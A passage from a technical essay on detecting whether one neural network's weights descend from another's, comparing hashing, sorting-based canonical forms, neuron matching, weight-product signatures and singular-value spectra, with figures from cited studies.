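| 3rd | (2.00, 0, 0) | (0, 2.01, 0) |

The hashes would differ even if the neurons lined up, because 2.03 isn't 2.00. A tolerance of 0.05 would fix that, but not the change in order. The changed neuron has moved from last place to first and pushed the other two down by one, so six of the nine numbers differ by about 2. The cosine similarity of the two sorted lists is exactly 0, whereas it would be 0.99998 with the neurons in their original order.

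### Why rounding doesn't save the hash

Post-training changes almost every tensor (one array of weights in the model file), so hashes can match almost none of them to the base model. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions, tensor by tensor. None of the 291 tensors in Llama-3.1-8B stayed identical, and only 2 of the 339 in Qwen2.5-7B did, both small bias vectors.

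Individual weights stay unchanged more often. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on human preferences left 76.0% of the weights in Tulu-3-8B unchanged, while the supervised fine-tuning before it left only 6.8% unchanged. Canonicalization can remove this partial agreement. If the changes are spread evenly, about 1,000 of a neuron's 4,096 incoming weights change. This changes the neuron's norm, so dividing by the norm changes all 4,096 weights.

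An obvious remedy is to round the canonical weights to a coarse grid before hashing. Rounding divides the number line into cells of width $q$ and replaces each weight with the centre of its cell. If a weight can lie anywhere in its cell, a shift of size $\delta$ carries it across a boundary with probability $\delta/q$. For $N$ weights that shift independently, the probability that none of them crosses is

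$$\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{q}\right)^N \approx e^{-N\delta/q}.$$

One up projection in Llama 2 7B has 11,008 × 4,096 weights, or about 45 million. Even with cells a million times wider than the shift, 45 weights cross a boundary on average, and the chance that no weight crosses one is about $e^{-45}$, or $3 \times 10^{-20}$.

For an even chance, the exponent $N\delta/q$ has to equal $\ln 2$, so the cells need a width of

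$$q = \frac{N\delta}{\ln 2} \approx 65{,}000{,}000\,\delta.$$

Saving normally distributed weights in bfloat16 shifts them by about 0.11% of their standard deviation on average. The rounding cells would therefore have to be 73,000 standard deviations wide. Every weight in every model would round to zero, so every model would have the same hash.

Rounding errors from 32-bit storage are 65,536 times smaller, but they still require cells about 1.1 standard deviations wide, so nearly all the weights fall into just five cells. A single hash of all 6.7 billion weights in the model would require cells about 150 times wider.

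Hashing each neuron's 4,096 incoming weights separately helps, but not enough. For one neuron's hash to have an even chance of staying the same, the cells must be about $5{,}900\,\delta$ wide. When the weight change comes from rounding to bfloat16, that width is still 6.6 standard deviations of the weights, so these cells round nearly every weight to zero.

The calculation assumes that weights can fall anywhere in their cells. This is reasonable after the checker has divided them by norms, but not when it reads them straight from a low-precision file. Those weights sit at the centres of their cells, so rounding them again removes small shifts. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) explains that rounding to bfloat16 undoes every change smaller than 1/512 of the weight, and some changes of up to 1/256.

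Coarser number formats round away larger weight changes. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes fine-tuning in a 4-bit format where, in one group of layers, 99.9% of the updates covered less than 1% of the distance to the nearest cell boundary, and the stored weights didn't change at all.

If only the order of neurons can vary, a checker can recover the parent's weights exactly from a slightly disturbed copy by rounding its weights to the parent's number format. This doesn't work once fine-tuning has moved weights to other values that the format can represent, as it did for over 90% of the weights in Tulu's supervised stage.

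A checker who knows that someone converted a file to another format can convert the original the same way. Rounding a weight gives the same result whether the neurons are reordered before or after, so two reordered copies will match again unless there are ties. This doesn't work for rescaling and changes of basis, where rounding errors can also build up. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) derives an error bound that grows with the number of transformations if each result is stored at low precision.

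Rounding the same weights to different formats can also produce models that behave differently, so a hash mismatch caused by rounding isn't always a false alarm. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) studies models that generate text in bfloat16 during training while the optimizer updates a 32-bit master copy. After training on a programming benchmark, one master copy gave answers averaging 1,679 tokens when converted to fp16, another 16-bit format, and 344 tokens when converted to bfloat16.

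### What misplaced neurons do to cosine similarity

Comparing weights within a tolerance, or by cosine similarity, takes care of small differences in the numbers. It doesn't help when neurons end up in the wrong places. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the neurons in place $i$ of the two sorted layers, the cosine similarity of the flattened layers is

$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{\sum_i a_i \cdot b_i}{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert}.$$

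A neuron that is still in its place contributes its full share to the sum. A misplaced neuron is multiplied by a different neuron, and two different neurons are usually almost orthogonal. With 4,096 independent normal weights each, their cosine is typically about 1/64, or 0.016, and as likely to be negative as positive, so these terms nearly cancel. If the norms are similar, the cosine of the two layers is therefore roughly the fraction of neurons left in place. (A neuron in the right place with the wrong sign subtracts its share.)

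*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* tests this estimate. It randomly reorders the 8,960 neurons in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which changes the layer's output by less than one part in 100,000. The cosine similarity between the layer's weights and those of the instruction-tuned version falls from about 1.000 to 0.002. A random reordering leaves one neuron in place on average, which alone would give a cosine of only 0.0001, so different neurons must have slightly similar weights.

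Shuffling attention heads in three models lowered the cosine to between 0.07 and 0.15. It probably stayed this high partly because there are few heads, so any head that happens to stay in place is a large share of the total. Rescaling normalization channels by random factors between 0.5 and 2 lowered the cosine much less, to between 0.94 and 0.97.

If noise typically moves a neuron by $r$ places, and $r is at least 3 or so, the probability that the neuron stays in its original place is about $0.4/r$. This is the height of a normal curve with standard deviation $r$ at its centre. In the earlier example of 11,008 neurons rounded to bfloat16, $r$ is about 18 in the middle of the order, so about 2% of the neurons there keep their place. More neurons keep their place near the ends, which are less crowded, so the share for the whole layer was about 5%. The cosine after sorting is therefore about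 0.05.

With 1% noise in the weights, the cosine between the original and the copy is only about 0.02 after sorting. If the copy's neurons were never shuffled, the cosine before sorting is 0.99995, so a checker should always compare the raw files first. Sorting barely helps even when the neurons were shuffled, since it raises the cosine from almost zero to 0.02.

Even a cosine of 0.02 means that about 190 neurons are in the same place in both files, when chance would put about one there. Someone who compares the cosine with 1, rather than with the values for unrelated pairs, will wrongly conclude that the models are unrelated.

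In attention heads, the axes can rotate as well as change places. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) compares the query, key and value matrices of language models before and after fine-tuning. The singular values barely change, but the leading singular vectors turn by 25 to 30 degrees (a cosine of about 0.9 with their old directions), and those with the smallest singular values turn by close to 90 degrees (a cosine near 0).

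These rotations are far larger than the earlier estimates for a single head with 1% random noise, which were at most about 3 degrees for regularly spaced singular values. One reason may be that whole matrices have more singular values than a single head, and so smaller gaps between them. Fine-tuning also doesn't act like independent noise. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, use singular values to identify models without choosing any axes, partly because singular values are stable.

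### How far ordinary changes move the weights

Perturbations are easiest to compare by their relative change, which is the norm of the difference between the old and new weights divided by the norm of the old weights. Some sources give a cosine similarity or a signal-to-noise ratio instead. A cosine similarity of $c$ close to 1 corresponds to a relative change of about $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$, and a signal-to-noise ratio of $S$ decibels corresponds to one of $10^{-S/20}$.

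In *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs*, Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) measured quantization errors in Qwen3-8B. For 4-bit integers with one scale factor per channel, the signal-to-noise ratio was often below 15 decibels, which means the weights changed by at least 18%. *INT v.s. FP* (2025) derives a gain of about 6 decibels for each extra bit, so 8-bit integers should change the weights by about 1%. A direct calculation for normally distributed weights gives a similar figure, 0.9%. In Zhao and colleagues' measurements, 8-bit floating-point formats were 5 to 10 decibels worse than 8-bit integers, which implies a change of 2% to 3%.

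Formats with a separate scale for each small block of weights do better at 4 bits. Bin Adil and Aamir compared Mistral-7B with a copy in one such format, Q4_K_M, and found a cosine of 0.998, which corresponds to a change of about 6%.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a relative change of about 0.11% in the attention and MLP weights of a 14-billion-parameter model. With LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, the change in a 32-billion-parameter model was 0.015% to 0.017%. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses a ratio based on absolute values that is about half the relative change. Its results for two Qwen2.5 models come to about 0.3% after reinforcement learning and to 0.7% and 1.9% after supervised fine-tuning. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) reports 0.8% for its own fine-tuning.

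Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model by combining several kinds of training. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* reports average changes from 0.6% for Mistral-7B-v0.3 to 15.6% for Llama-3.2-1B, and 61% for an older model, the first Gemma 2B.

Continued pretraining, which trains a finished base model on a large amount of new text, changes the weights much more. For four Qwen2.5 models specialized in code or mathematics, the same paper reports cosines of 0.53 to 0.75 with the base model and relative changes of 0.31 to 0.83. Three of the four changes look too small for their cosines, probably because the calculation divided by the sum of both models' norms. Doubling those three puts all four changes between about 0.60 and 0.95.

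The last column of the table gives the estimated cosine after sorting a layer of 11,008 neurons by norm. The estimate assumes that the norms have a spread of 20% and that the weights change independently, which is only roughly true of real training.

| Perturbation | Relative change | Source | Estimated cosine after sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with LoRA | 0.015–0.017% | *What Broke & Why* | 0.96 |
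| Reinforcement learning, all weights | 0.1–0.3% | *What Broke & Why*; *Sparse but Critical* | 0.8–0.5 |
| Conversion to bfloat16 | 0.17% | calculated for normal weights | 0.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.7–1.9% | *Sparse but Critical*; *Scale-QLoRA* | 0.3–0.1 |
| 8-bit integers | about 1% | calculated from 4-bit results | 0.2 |
| 8-bit floating point | 2–3% | Zhao and colleagues | under 0.1 |
| 4-bit format with block scales | about 6% | Bin Adil and Aamir | 0.05 |
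| 4-bit integers, one scale per channel | often 18% or more | Zhao and colleagues | 0.02 or less |
| Base model to chat model | 0.6–16% | *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* | 0.3–0.02 |
| Continued pretraining | about 60–95% | *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* | under 0.01 |

Conversion to bfloat16 can change the weights more than reinforcement learning does, so the size of a change doesn't reveal its cause. For example, Bin Adil and Aamir's lineage tool labelled one fine-tune of Llama 2 7B a quantized copy, because its cosine with the base model was 0.9998 and the two models' files used different number formats. They also warn that the tool classifies a 4-bit copy of a base model as a fine-tune.

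### What a match and a mismatch prove

If two weight files have exactly the same canonical form, they lie in the same orbit. Each file's canonical form belongs to that file's orbit, so if the forms are equal, the orbits share a member and are therefore the same. This holds even if the canonicalization rule is unstable, provided the checker uses only symmetry transformations and doesn't round coarsely before comparing. If the checker also blanks out dead neurons or merges duplicates, a match shows only that the two files compute the same function.

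Two separate training runs are very unlikely to produce an exact match in a large model, so a match is also strong evidence of common origin. A match on part of the file can be informative too. *What Broke & Why* describes a LoRA run that left the embeddings (the vectors that represent vocabulary entries), the normalization scales and the output layer unchanged. A checker that hashed each tensor separately would find that these still matched, even though the hash of the whole file had changed.

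A mismatch doesn't show that two models are unrelated. They may even compute the same function, because a canonical form usually covers only some of the ways that different weights can do so. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (2026) notes this limit in its own form for ReLU networks, which normalizes and then sorts the neurons. More often, the second model is a descendant whose weights have moved out of its parent's orbit through ordinary training. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* distinguishes whether two models are essentially the same, which a canonical form can answer, from how close they are, which needs a measure of distance. Questions about descent are mostly of the second kind.

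A mismatch is only weak evidence against descent. Suppose a checker thinks a model is equally likely to be a descendant or unrelated, and that 5% of descendants are unperturbed copies, which would match exactly. A mismatch then lowers the probability of descent from 50% to 48.7%.

Even a low cosine between the raw files can wrongly suggest that two models were trained independently. The abstract of *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* describes Qwen2.5-Coder as independently trained and gives its cosine with the general base model as about 0.64. But the paper later cites Qwen's technical report, which says the coding model started from that base model's weights.

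Changes too small to affect a model's quality can prevent an exact match, so someone with a motive could add them deliberately. A mismatch therefore can't clear a developer accused of copying. Bin Adil and Aamir treat missing evidence similarly. When their tool can't compute one of its measures, it uses the average from unrelated pairs of models instead, so that the missing value doesn't count for or against descent.

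## Methods that tolerate ties and small changes

A checker who expects perturbations can avoid requiring one exact neuron order by treating nearly tied neurons as tied, matching one model's neurons to another's, or computing invariants, which don't depend on the order.

### Treating near-ties as ties

Suppose four neurons have norms 9, 5.001, 5 and 2. With a tolerance of 0.01, the checker groups the middle two together, sorts the groups by norm, and ignores the order within each group. Two files match if their corresponding groups contain the same neurons. If a perturbation raises 5 to 5.002, the middle two neurons would swap places in a strict sort, but the groups don't change.

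The jump still exists, but it now occurs at the edge of the tolerance. Neurons with norms 5.0101 and 5 belong to separate groups, and lowering the larger norm by 0.0002 puts them in the same group. The order of a pair changes when the difference between its norms passes zero, while the grouping changes when the difference passes either 0.01 or −0.01. If the tolerance is small compared with the spread of the norms, differences near each edge are about as common as differences near zero, so a perturbation changes the grouping of about twice as many pairs as it reverses. In the layer of 170 neurons where rounding to bfloat16 causes one inversion, it also moves about two pairs across the edge of the tolerance, so grouping makes an exact match less likely.

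Tolerances do help when exact ties are common, as in symmetric molecules, where several atoms can be equally far from the centre. Without a tolerance, any perturbation breaks such a tie in an arbitrary way. Sanchez and colleagues measured the effect for LexiCan, their canonical form for point clouds, which treats two lengths as tied if they differ by less than a chosen fraction of the cloud's radius. They perturbed 1,000 symmetric molecules and counted how often the canonical form moved more than ten times as far as the molecule did:

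| Tolerance | Perturbations magnified more than tenfold | Time per molecule |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-9}$ | 53.4% | 1.35 ms |
| $10^{-5}$ | 37.3% | 1.80 ms |
| $10^{-3}$ | 20.8% | 1.83 ms |
| $10^{-1}$ | 3.6% | 2.01 ms |

A larger tolerance slows the algorithm because more ties leave more candidate positions to compare. Sanchez and colleagues also warn that a larger tolerance can give rotated copies of one cloud different canonical forms, because the algorithm then ignores real differences. That never happened in this test, and they chose a tolerance of $10^{-3}$.

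Their proof of continuity almost everywhere shows that the remaining jumps are at the edges of the bins into which the program sorts values. With a tolerance of 0.01, two of these edges are at about 0.0038 and 0.0138, so 0.0138 shares a bin with 0.0039 but not with 0.0139, which is much closer to it.

In a trained layer, equal norms are mostly coincidences and not symmetries, so there is less to gain. Wide layers have another problem. The tolerance has to exceed the changes it is meant to absorb, and those are often larger than the gaps between neighbouring norms. Suppose the checker sets the tolerance to three standard deviations of the change in the difference between two norms, and joins neighbours that are closer than this. For the layer of 11,008 neurons from the earlier examples, I estimate the following groups, assuming normally distributed norms:

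| Spread of the norms | Perturbation | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | rounding to bfloat16 | one group holds about 99% of the neurons |
| 1.1% | 1% noise in every weight | one group holds about 99.9% |
| 20% | rounding to bfloat16 | about 1,250 groups, averaging 65 neurons in the middle of the order |
| 20% | 1% noise in every weight | one group holds over 80% |

The 1,250 groups in the third row aren't stable either. Rounding would remove roughly 200 of the boundaries between them and create about as many new ones.

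If one group holds the whole layer, no neuron can move into another group, but the group is only an unordered set of neurons. Comparing two such sets still requires finding which neurons correspond.

### Blocks of singular directions

Attention heads allow a similar repair. When several singular values are nearly equal, their directions are unstable but the subspace they span is not. The checker can collect the directions $u_i$ of such a block as the columns of a matrix $U_b$ and compute the projector

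$$P = U_b U_b^\top,$$

which maps every vector to the nearest point of the subspace. Rotating the directions within the block replaces $U_b$ by $U_bR$, and $U_bRR^\top U_b^\top$ is still $P$. Sign flips cancel in the same way. In the earlier 2 × 2 example, a change of 0.001 turned the axes by 32 degrees. The two directions form a single block that fills the plane, so $P$ is the identity matrix before and after. By the bounds on singular vectors, $P$ changes little as long as the block's singular values are well separated from the others.

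Projectors alone lose some information. Compare the head products

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$M_1$ and $M_2$ both have singular values 1 and 1, and their query-side and key-side projectors are all the identity matrix. But if two positions both have the activations (1, 0), their score is 1 with $M_1$ and 0 with $M_2$. The checker should therefore also compare $U_bV_b^\top$, which records how query directions pair with key directions. This product doesn't depend on the choice of axes either, because any rotation acts on both $U_b$ and $V_b$ and cancels in the product.

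Blocks in heads stay smaller than groups in layers of neurons, because singular values repel each other. In the random head with 128 directions and 1% noise, if the checker joins neighbouring singular values whose directions would typically turn by more than 6 degrees, it joins about 18% of the neighbouring pairs in the middle of the range, and most blocks contain one or two directions. If the limit is 1 degree, nearly all 128 directions merge, and the checker might as well compare the head products themselves, as Theus and colleagues do.

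### Matching neurons to a reference

After their attempts at ranking failed, De Sousa Trias and colleagues matched each neuron to one in the original model:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the incoming weights of every neuron in a layer of the original and every neuron in the same layer of the altered copy.
2. For each original neuron, choose the most similar neuron in the copy.
3. Rearrange the copy's layer accordingly, along with the next layer's incoming weights.
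4. Continue with the next layer.

The layers have to come in this order because the order of a neuron's incoming weights depends on the order of the neurons in the previous layer. Step 2 can match two original neurons to the same partner. Assignment algorithms, such as the one in Git Re-Basin, prevent this by matching all the neurons in a layer together.

Matching works where sorting fails because it uses much more information about each neuron. Sorting compares norms, which are single numbers, and with 11,008 of them many are bound to be close together. Matching compares directions in 4,096 dimensions, where there is enough room for neurons to stay well separated. Two random neurons typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the highest cosine between a given neuron and any of its 11,007 wrong partners is only about 0.06, and the highest for any wrong pair in the layer is about 0.09.

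The right partner scores far higher. If a perturbation adds independent noise of relative size $r$, the cosine between a neuron and its perturbed copy is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}.$$

This is 0.99995 for 1% noise, 0.98 for the 18% change from coarse 4-bit quantization, and 0.71 when the noise is as large as the weights. It falls to 0.09 only when the noise is about 11 times as large as the weights.

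Alignment also avoids the discontinuity of canonical forms, because the smallest distance from a model to the reference, over all reorderings and sign flips, changes by no more than the weights do. If a perturbation moves the weights by 0.001, the reordering and sign flips that were best before now give a distance at most 0.001 larger, so the smallest distance can't grow by more than that. By the same argument in reverse, it can't shrink by more than that either. A small perturbation may still change which reordering is best, but only to one that was already about as good.

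De Sousa Trias and colleagues tested nine image and video networks. They shuffled the next-to-last layer, altered the weights, and measured the percentage of neurons that matching returned to their original positions:

| Change to the weights | Networks with 100% recovery | Lowest recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% more training | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| 8-bit quantization | 8 of 9 | 98.4% |
| 4-bit quantization | 7 of 9 | 85.5% |
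| Noise as large as the weights | 8 of 9 | 75.7% |
| Noise seven times as large | 1 of 9 | 8.2% |
| Removing the smallest 91% of weights | 6 of 9 | 65.9% |
| Removing the smallest 99% of weights | 1 of 9 | 25.9% |

Neurons could often still be matched after the network had become too inaccurate to be useful. At 4 bits, the four classifiers trained on ImageNet got at least 96% of images wrong, but all their neurons were still identifiable. The compact object detector YOLO-v5n had most of the lowest scores, possibly because its neurons have fewer weights, which leaves a smaller margin between right and wrong matches.

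Cosine similarity ignores a neuron's norm, so a score of 1 doesn't prove that the neuron is unchanged. De Sousa Trias and colleagues show a network that no longer detects a pedestrian after a change of scale, although every cosine is still 1. They recommend checking the norms too. For ReLU neurons, where rescaling can be a symmetry transformation, the product of the incoming and outgoing norms is a better check.

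Some dead and duplicate neurons are hard to match. A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero has no direction to compare. Two duplicates have the same incoming weights, so the checker can distinguish them only by their outgoing weights, and even that may fail if training has changed how the duplicates split their total outgoing weight. A silent ReLU neuron still gives an excellent match if a descendant has inherited it unchanged.

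Matching pairs neurons to maximize similarity, so it raises the measured similarity even between unrelated networks. Two unrelated random layers have an average cosine of about zero before matching and about 0.06 after it. Independently trained networks may score higher if they have learned some of the same features. The checker should therefore use unrelated models that have gone through the same matching as the baseline.

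For a layer with the dimensions of Llama 2 7B, computing all the cosines takes about 500 billion multiplications. This is easy for one pair of models, but the total becomes large if a registry has to compare each new model with thousands of others.

### Products of outgoing and incoming weights

An invariant avoids the question of which neuron is which. If $W_{\text{in}}$ holds a layer's incoming weights and $W_{\text{out}}$ its outgoing weights, their product is a sum over neurons,

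$$M = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}} = \sum_j a_j w_j^\top.$$

Reordering the neurons only reorders the terms of the sum, and rescalings and sign flips cancel within each term. For a gated MLP, the product of the up and down projections has the same properties.

The product also copes with many of the free weights that defeat canonical forms. A neuron with zero outgoing weights adds nothing to $M$, whatever its incoming weights are. Two duplicates add the same total however they divide their outgoing weight. Even the earlier diverging pair of tanh neurons, with incoming weights $1+h$ and $1$ and outgoing weights $1/h$ and $-1/h$, contributes $(1+h)/h - 1/h = 1$ for every $h$. (This doesn't work for every such family. A neuron with outgoing weight $e^{2b}$ and incoming weight 1 contributes $e^{2b}$, which grows with the bias $b$.)

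Small changes in the weights cause small changes in $M$. If both matrices have independent random weights and receive 1% noise, $M$ changes by about 1.4%, and the cosine between the old and new $M$ is 0.9999. The corresponding cosine after sorting by norm was about 0.02.

However, $M$ omits the biases, the activation function and, for gated neurons, the gate. Mixing the hidden neurons by an arbitrary invertible matrix leaves $M$ unchanged but usually changes the network's function, so two networks with the same $M$ can compute different functions.

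Thakur and Khoury base their lineage test on this product. It applies to residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input, as transformer blocks do. The test has five steps:

1. Compute $M$ for every block of both models.
2. Subtract the part of $M$ that is a multiple of the identity matrix, leaving $R = M - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(M)}{d}I$, where $\mathrm{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries and $d$ is the number of rows.
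3. Divide $R$ by its norm to get the block's signature.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of signatures from the two models, giving less weight to blocks whose identity part is weak, and find the best one-to-one matching of blocks.
5. Average the similarities of the matched blocks, and call the models related if the result exceeds the highest score between the reference and any independently trained model.

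Step 2 is necessary because training gives $M$ a sizeable identity part even when the models are unrelated. A test based on that part alone did slightly worse than guessing. In small GPT-2-style models, removing the identity part lowered the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

These small models had about 30 million parameters each. Thakur and Khoury trained eight of them from scratch on simple stories, made descendants of each, and kept three families for the final test:

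| Second model | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized to 8 or 6 bits | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned for one pass through the data | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30% to 70% | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| Distilled student | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Independently trained | 0.003 | 0.000 |

No unrelated model scored above 0.004. Ordinary cosine similarity also separated all the related pairs from the unrelated ones, so the new test is no more accurate on undisguised files.

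The difference appears after symmetry transformations. Thakur and Khoury transformed the second model in each of 52 pairs of small residual networks, 30 related and 22 unrelated. They report the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0.5 for guessing:

| Transformation | Product signatures | Alignment | Raw cosine | Singular values of single matrices |
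|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| Rescaling by factors from 0.1 to 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.0 |
| Both, then fine-tuning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.0 |

The gap between the average scores of related and unrelated pairs, measured in standard deviations, is more informative than these probabilities. For the product signatures, it stayed at 53.0 under every exact symmetry and fell to 49.1 after the later fine-tuning. For alignment, it fell from 48.2 to 45.0. For raw cosine, it fell from 76.3 to 2.1 after permutation alone.

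Rescaling left the raw cosine's margin at exactly 76.3. The margin would probably have changed if every neuron had its own factor and the cosine covered whole matrices, so the rescaling test may have been easier than it sounds. This doesn't affect the product signatures, whose invariance follows from algebra.

On the GPT-2-style models, which use GELU and so don't allow rescaling, the product signatures again separated all pairs after permutation. Comparing two models took 5 milliseconds with signatures and 388 with alignment. Permuting the neurons in descendants of four public models with 7 to 8 billion parameters changed the score by less than one part in ten million. Thakur and Khoury didn't test permutation followed by fine-tuning at that size.

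They also compared Llama 2 7B with ten undisguised public models. Its chat version scored 0.995, and Vicuna, another chat model built on it, scored 0.996. Code Llama, which had extensive further training on code, scored only 0.336. Seven independently trained models scored close to zero. In the text, all seven are below 0.00005, but the paper's table lists 0.0004 for OpenLLaMA. Code Llama's score is more than 800 times even that higher figure. The formal evidence is weaker than this ratio suggests, because scoring higher than seven unrelated models only supports a p-value of 1/8.

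A low score doesn't rule out that a suspect model was derived from another. In a small network, Thakur and Khoury found that deliberate optimization could lower the score to that of an unrelated model while raising the error by 1.5%. They also copied only some blocks from one network into another, and the score was lower when they copied fewer blocks.

They acknowledge that the invariance fails when the activations that run between layers are rotated by a matrix $Q$, which turns $M$ into $QMQ^\top$. The identity part stays the same, but the rest changes and the similarity disappears. They consider this a minor problem because the learned scales in normalization layers normally prevent such a rotation from preserving the function. However, an RMSNorm model does allow the rotation once those scales are multiplied into the next matrices, so the problem is larger than they suggest. A checker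 should at least multiply the scales into the matrices of both models before comparing them, which also removes the freedom to rescale individual channels. It should not treat a score near zero as proof of independence.

### Singular-value spectra

The singular values of $QMQ^\top$ are the same as those of $M$, so such a rotation doesn't affect a test that uses only singular values. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of this kind for attention layers, called GhostSpec. For each layer, it computes the singular values of $W_QW_K^\top$ and $W_VW_O$, where each matrix contains all the heads side by side. Each product is the sum of the individual head products, so it doesn't depend on the order of the heads or the choice of axes inside them.

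To compare two layers, GhostSpec keeps only the larger singular values, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and takes the mean squared difference. A second algorithm pairs the layers of the two models, with a penalty for skipping layers, so that models of different depths can be compared. The last step converts the average difference into a score. Identical models score 0.976 rather than 1 because of the constants in the formula.

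Near-ties don't cause problems here, because singular values stay stable even when their singular vectors rotate. In a preliminary test on the separate query, key, value and output matrices, Wang and colleagues found an average squared difference of 0.0002 between Llama 2 7B and four of its fine-tuned descendants, and 0.0183 between Llama 2 7B and four unrelated models.

The singular values of the separate matrices aren't enough once someone has changed the axes inside the attention heads. For a transformed copy of Llama 2 7B Chat, they gave a score of only 0.26, while the singular values of the matrices' products gave 0.976.

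Wang and colleagues tested GhostSpec on 55 pairs of models. Some scores against Llama 2 7B were:

| Second model | Relation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | fine-tuned | 0.976 |
| Llemma 7B | further trained on mathematics | 0.953 |
| 70% of weights removed, then retrained | pruned | 0.965 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B | cut down to a smaller architecture | 0.889 |
| OPT-6.7B | unrelated | 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | unrelated | 0.000 |

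With a threshold of 0.85, the F1 score was 0.987. F1 combines the share of related pairs that a test finds with the share of its positive results that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect test. The best competing method, which compares internal activations on sample text, reached 0.961. But Wang and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximize F1 on the same 55 pairs, so these figures are optimistic.

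The fixed thresholds then classified all 12 new pairs correctly. In one of these pairs, a simpler version of GhostSpec, which compares only how the average singular value varies from layer to layer, gave an unrelated model a score of 0.6097, just under its threshold of 0.61.

Extracting the spectra from a model with 8 billion parameters took 132 seconds on one graphics card, and comparing two 7-billion-parameter models took a quarter of a second. A registry could therefore store the spectra of all its models and check each new model quickly. It could also store the product signatures, but they take far more space because 32 matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 contain 537 million numbers.

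A spectrum is small because it drops all the directions, which also makes it weaker evidence. Very different matrices can have the same spectrum. Large random matrices of equal dimensions have nearly identical spectra, so two freshly initialized models would look related. GhostSpec relies on training to make spectra distinctive, and OPT's score of 0.503 suggests that training doesn't always do so to the same degree. Wang and colleagues found that Pangu-Pro-MoE, a disputed case, was most similar to Qwen2.5-14B and a fine-tuned version of it among the models they compared. They rightly call this a potential connection that needs further evidence.

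### Learned forms and activation regions

A neural network can also learn to produce a standard version of another network's weights. In *Symmetry-Aware Graph Metanetwork Autoencoders*, Boufalis, Carrasco-Pollo and colleagues (2025) train an encoder that turns a network's weights into a short vector and a decoder that turns the vector back into weights. By design, the encoder gives the same vector for all reordered and rescaled copies of a network, so the decoder returns the same weights for all of them without a sorting step.

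This doesn't contradict the theorem that canonical forms can't be continuous, because the new weights generally lie outside the original orbit. Training only pushes them towards computing the same function as the original weights. For small ReLU image classifiers with only 16 channels per layer, the decoded network's accuracy differed from the original's by 1.1 percentage points on average. That may be good enough for merging models, Boufalis and colleagues' goal, but a checker would be comparing approximations of the original networks. The encoder that handles rescaling doesn't yet support transformers.

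*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* describes each ReLU neuron by which inputs in a fixed sample activate it. The distance between two neurons is one minus the number of inputs that activate both, divided by the number that activate at least one. If five inputs activate one neuron, and four of those five plus one other activate the second, the distance is $1 - 4/6$, or one third. An assignment algorithm then pairs the neurons of the two networks.

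Rescaling a neuron doesn't change which inputs activate it, and a small perturbation changes this only for inputs near the activation boundary. However, the comparison depends on the sample of inputs, and it can't distinguish between neurons that are inactive on the whole sample. Independently trained neurons can also respond to the same inputs, so similar activation regions are stronger evidence of similar behaviour than of shared ancestry.

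### How the methods compare

The table leaves out weighted frames, which cost too much for wide layers.

| Method | Needs a reference model | At near-ties | At dead or duplicate neurons | Main cost | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance groups | no | jumps at the edge of the tolerance | free weights can change the groups | sorting, then matching within groups | nearly the same weights, up to order |
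| Alignment | yes | best similarity changes continuously | zero weights have no direction; duplicates are ambiguous | about 500 billion multiplications per wide layer and pair | similar weights, and probably shared ancestry |
| Product signatures | no | no order to disturb | zero outgoing weights and duplicates cause no trouble | one large matrix product per block; much storage | shared ancestry, if unrelated models score much lower |
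| Singular-value spectra | no | values move only slightly | zero singular values cause no trouble | about two minutes for 8 billion parameters; little storage | similar spectra, which is weaker evidence of ancestry |
| Learned forms | no | no sorting step | not tested | training an encoder and decoder | approximately the same function |
| Activation regions | yes, and sample inputs | regions shift gradually | silent neurons look identical | running the sample, then matching | similar behaviour on the sample |
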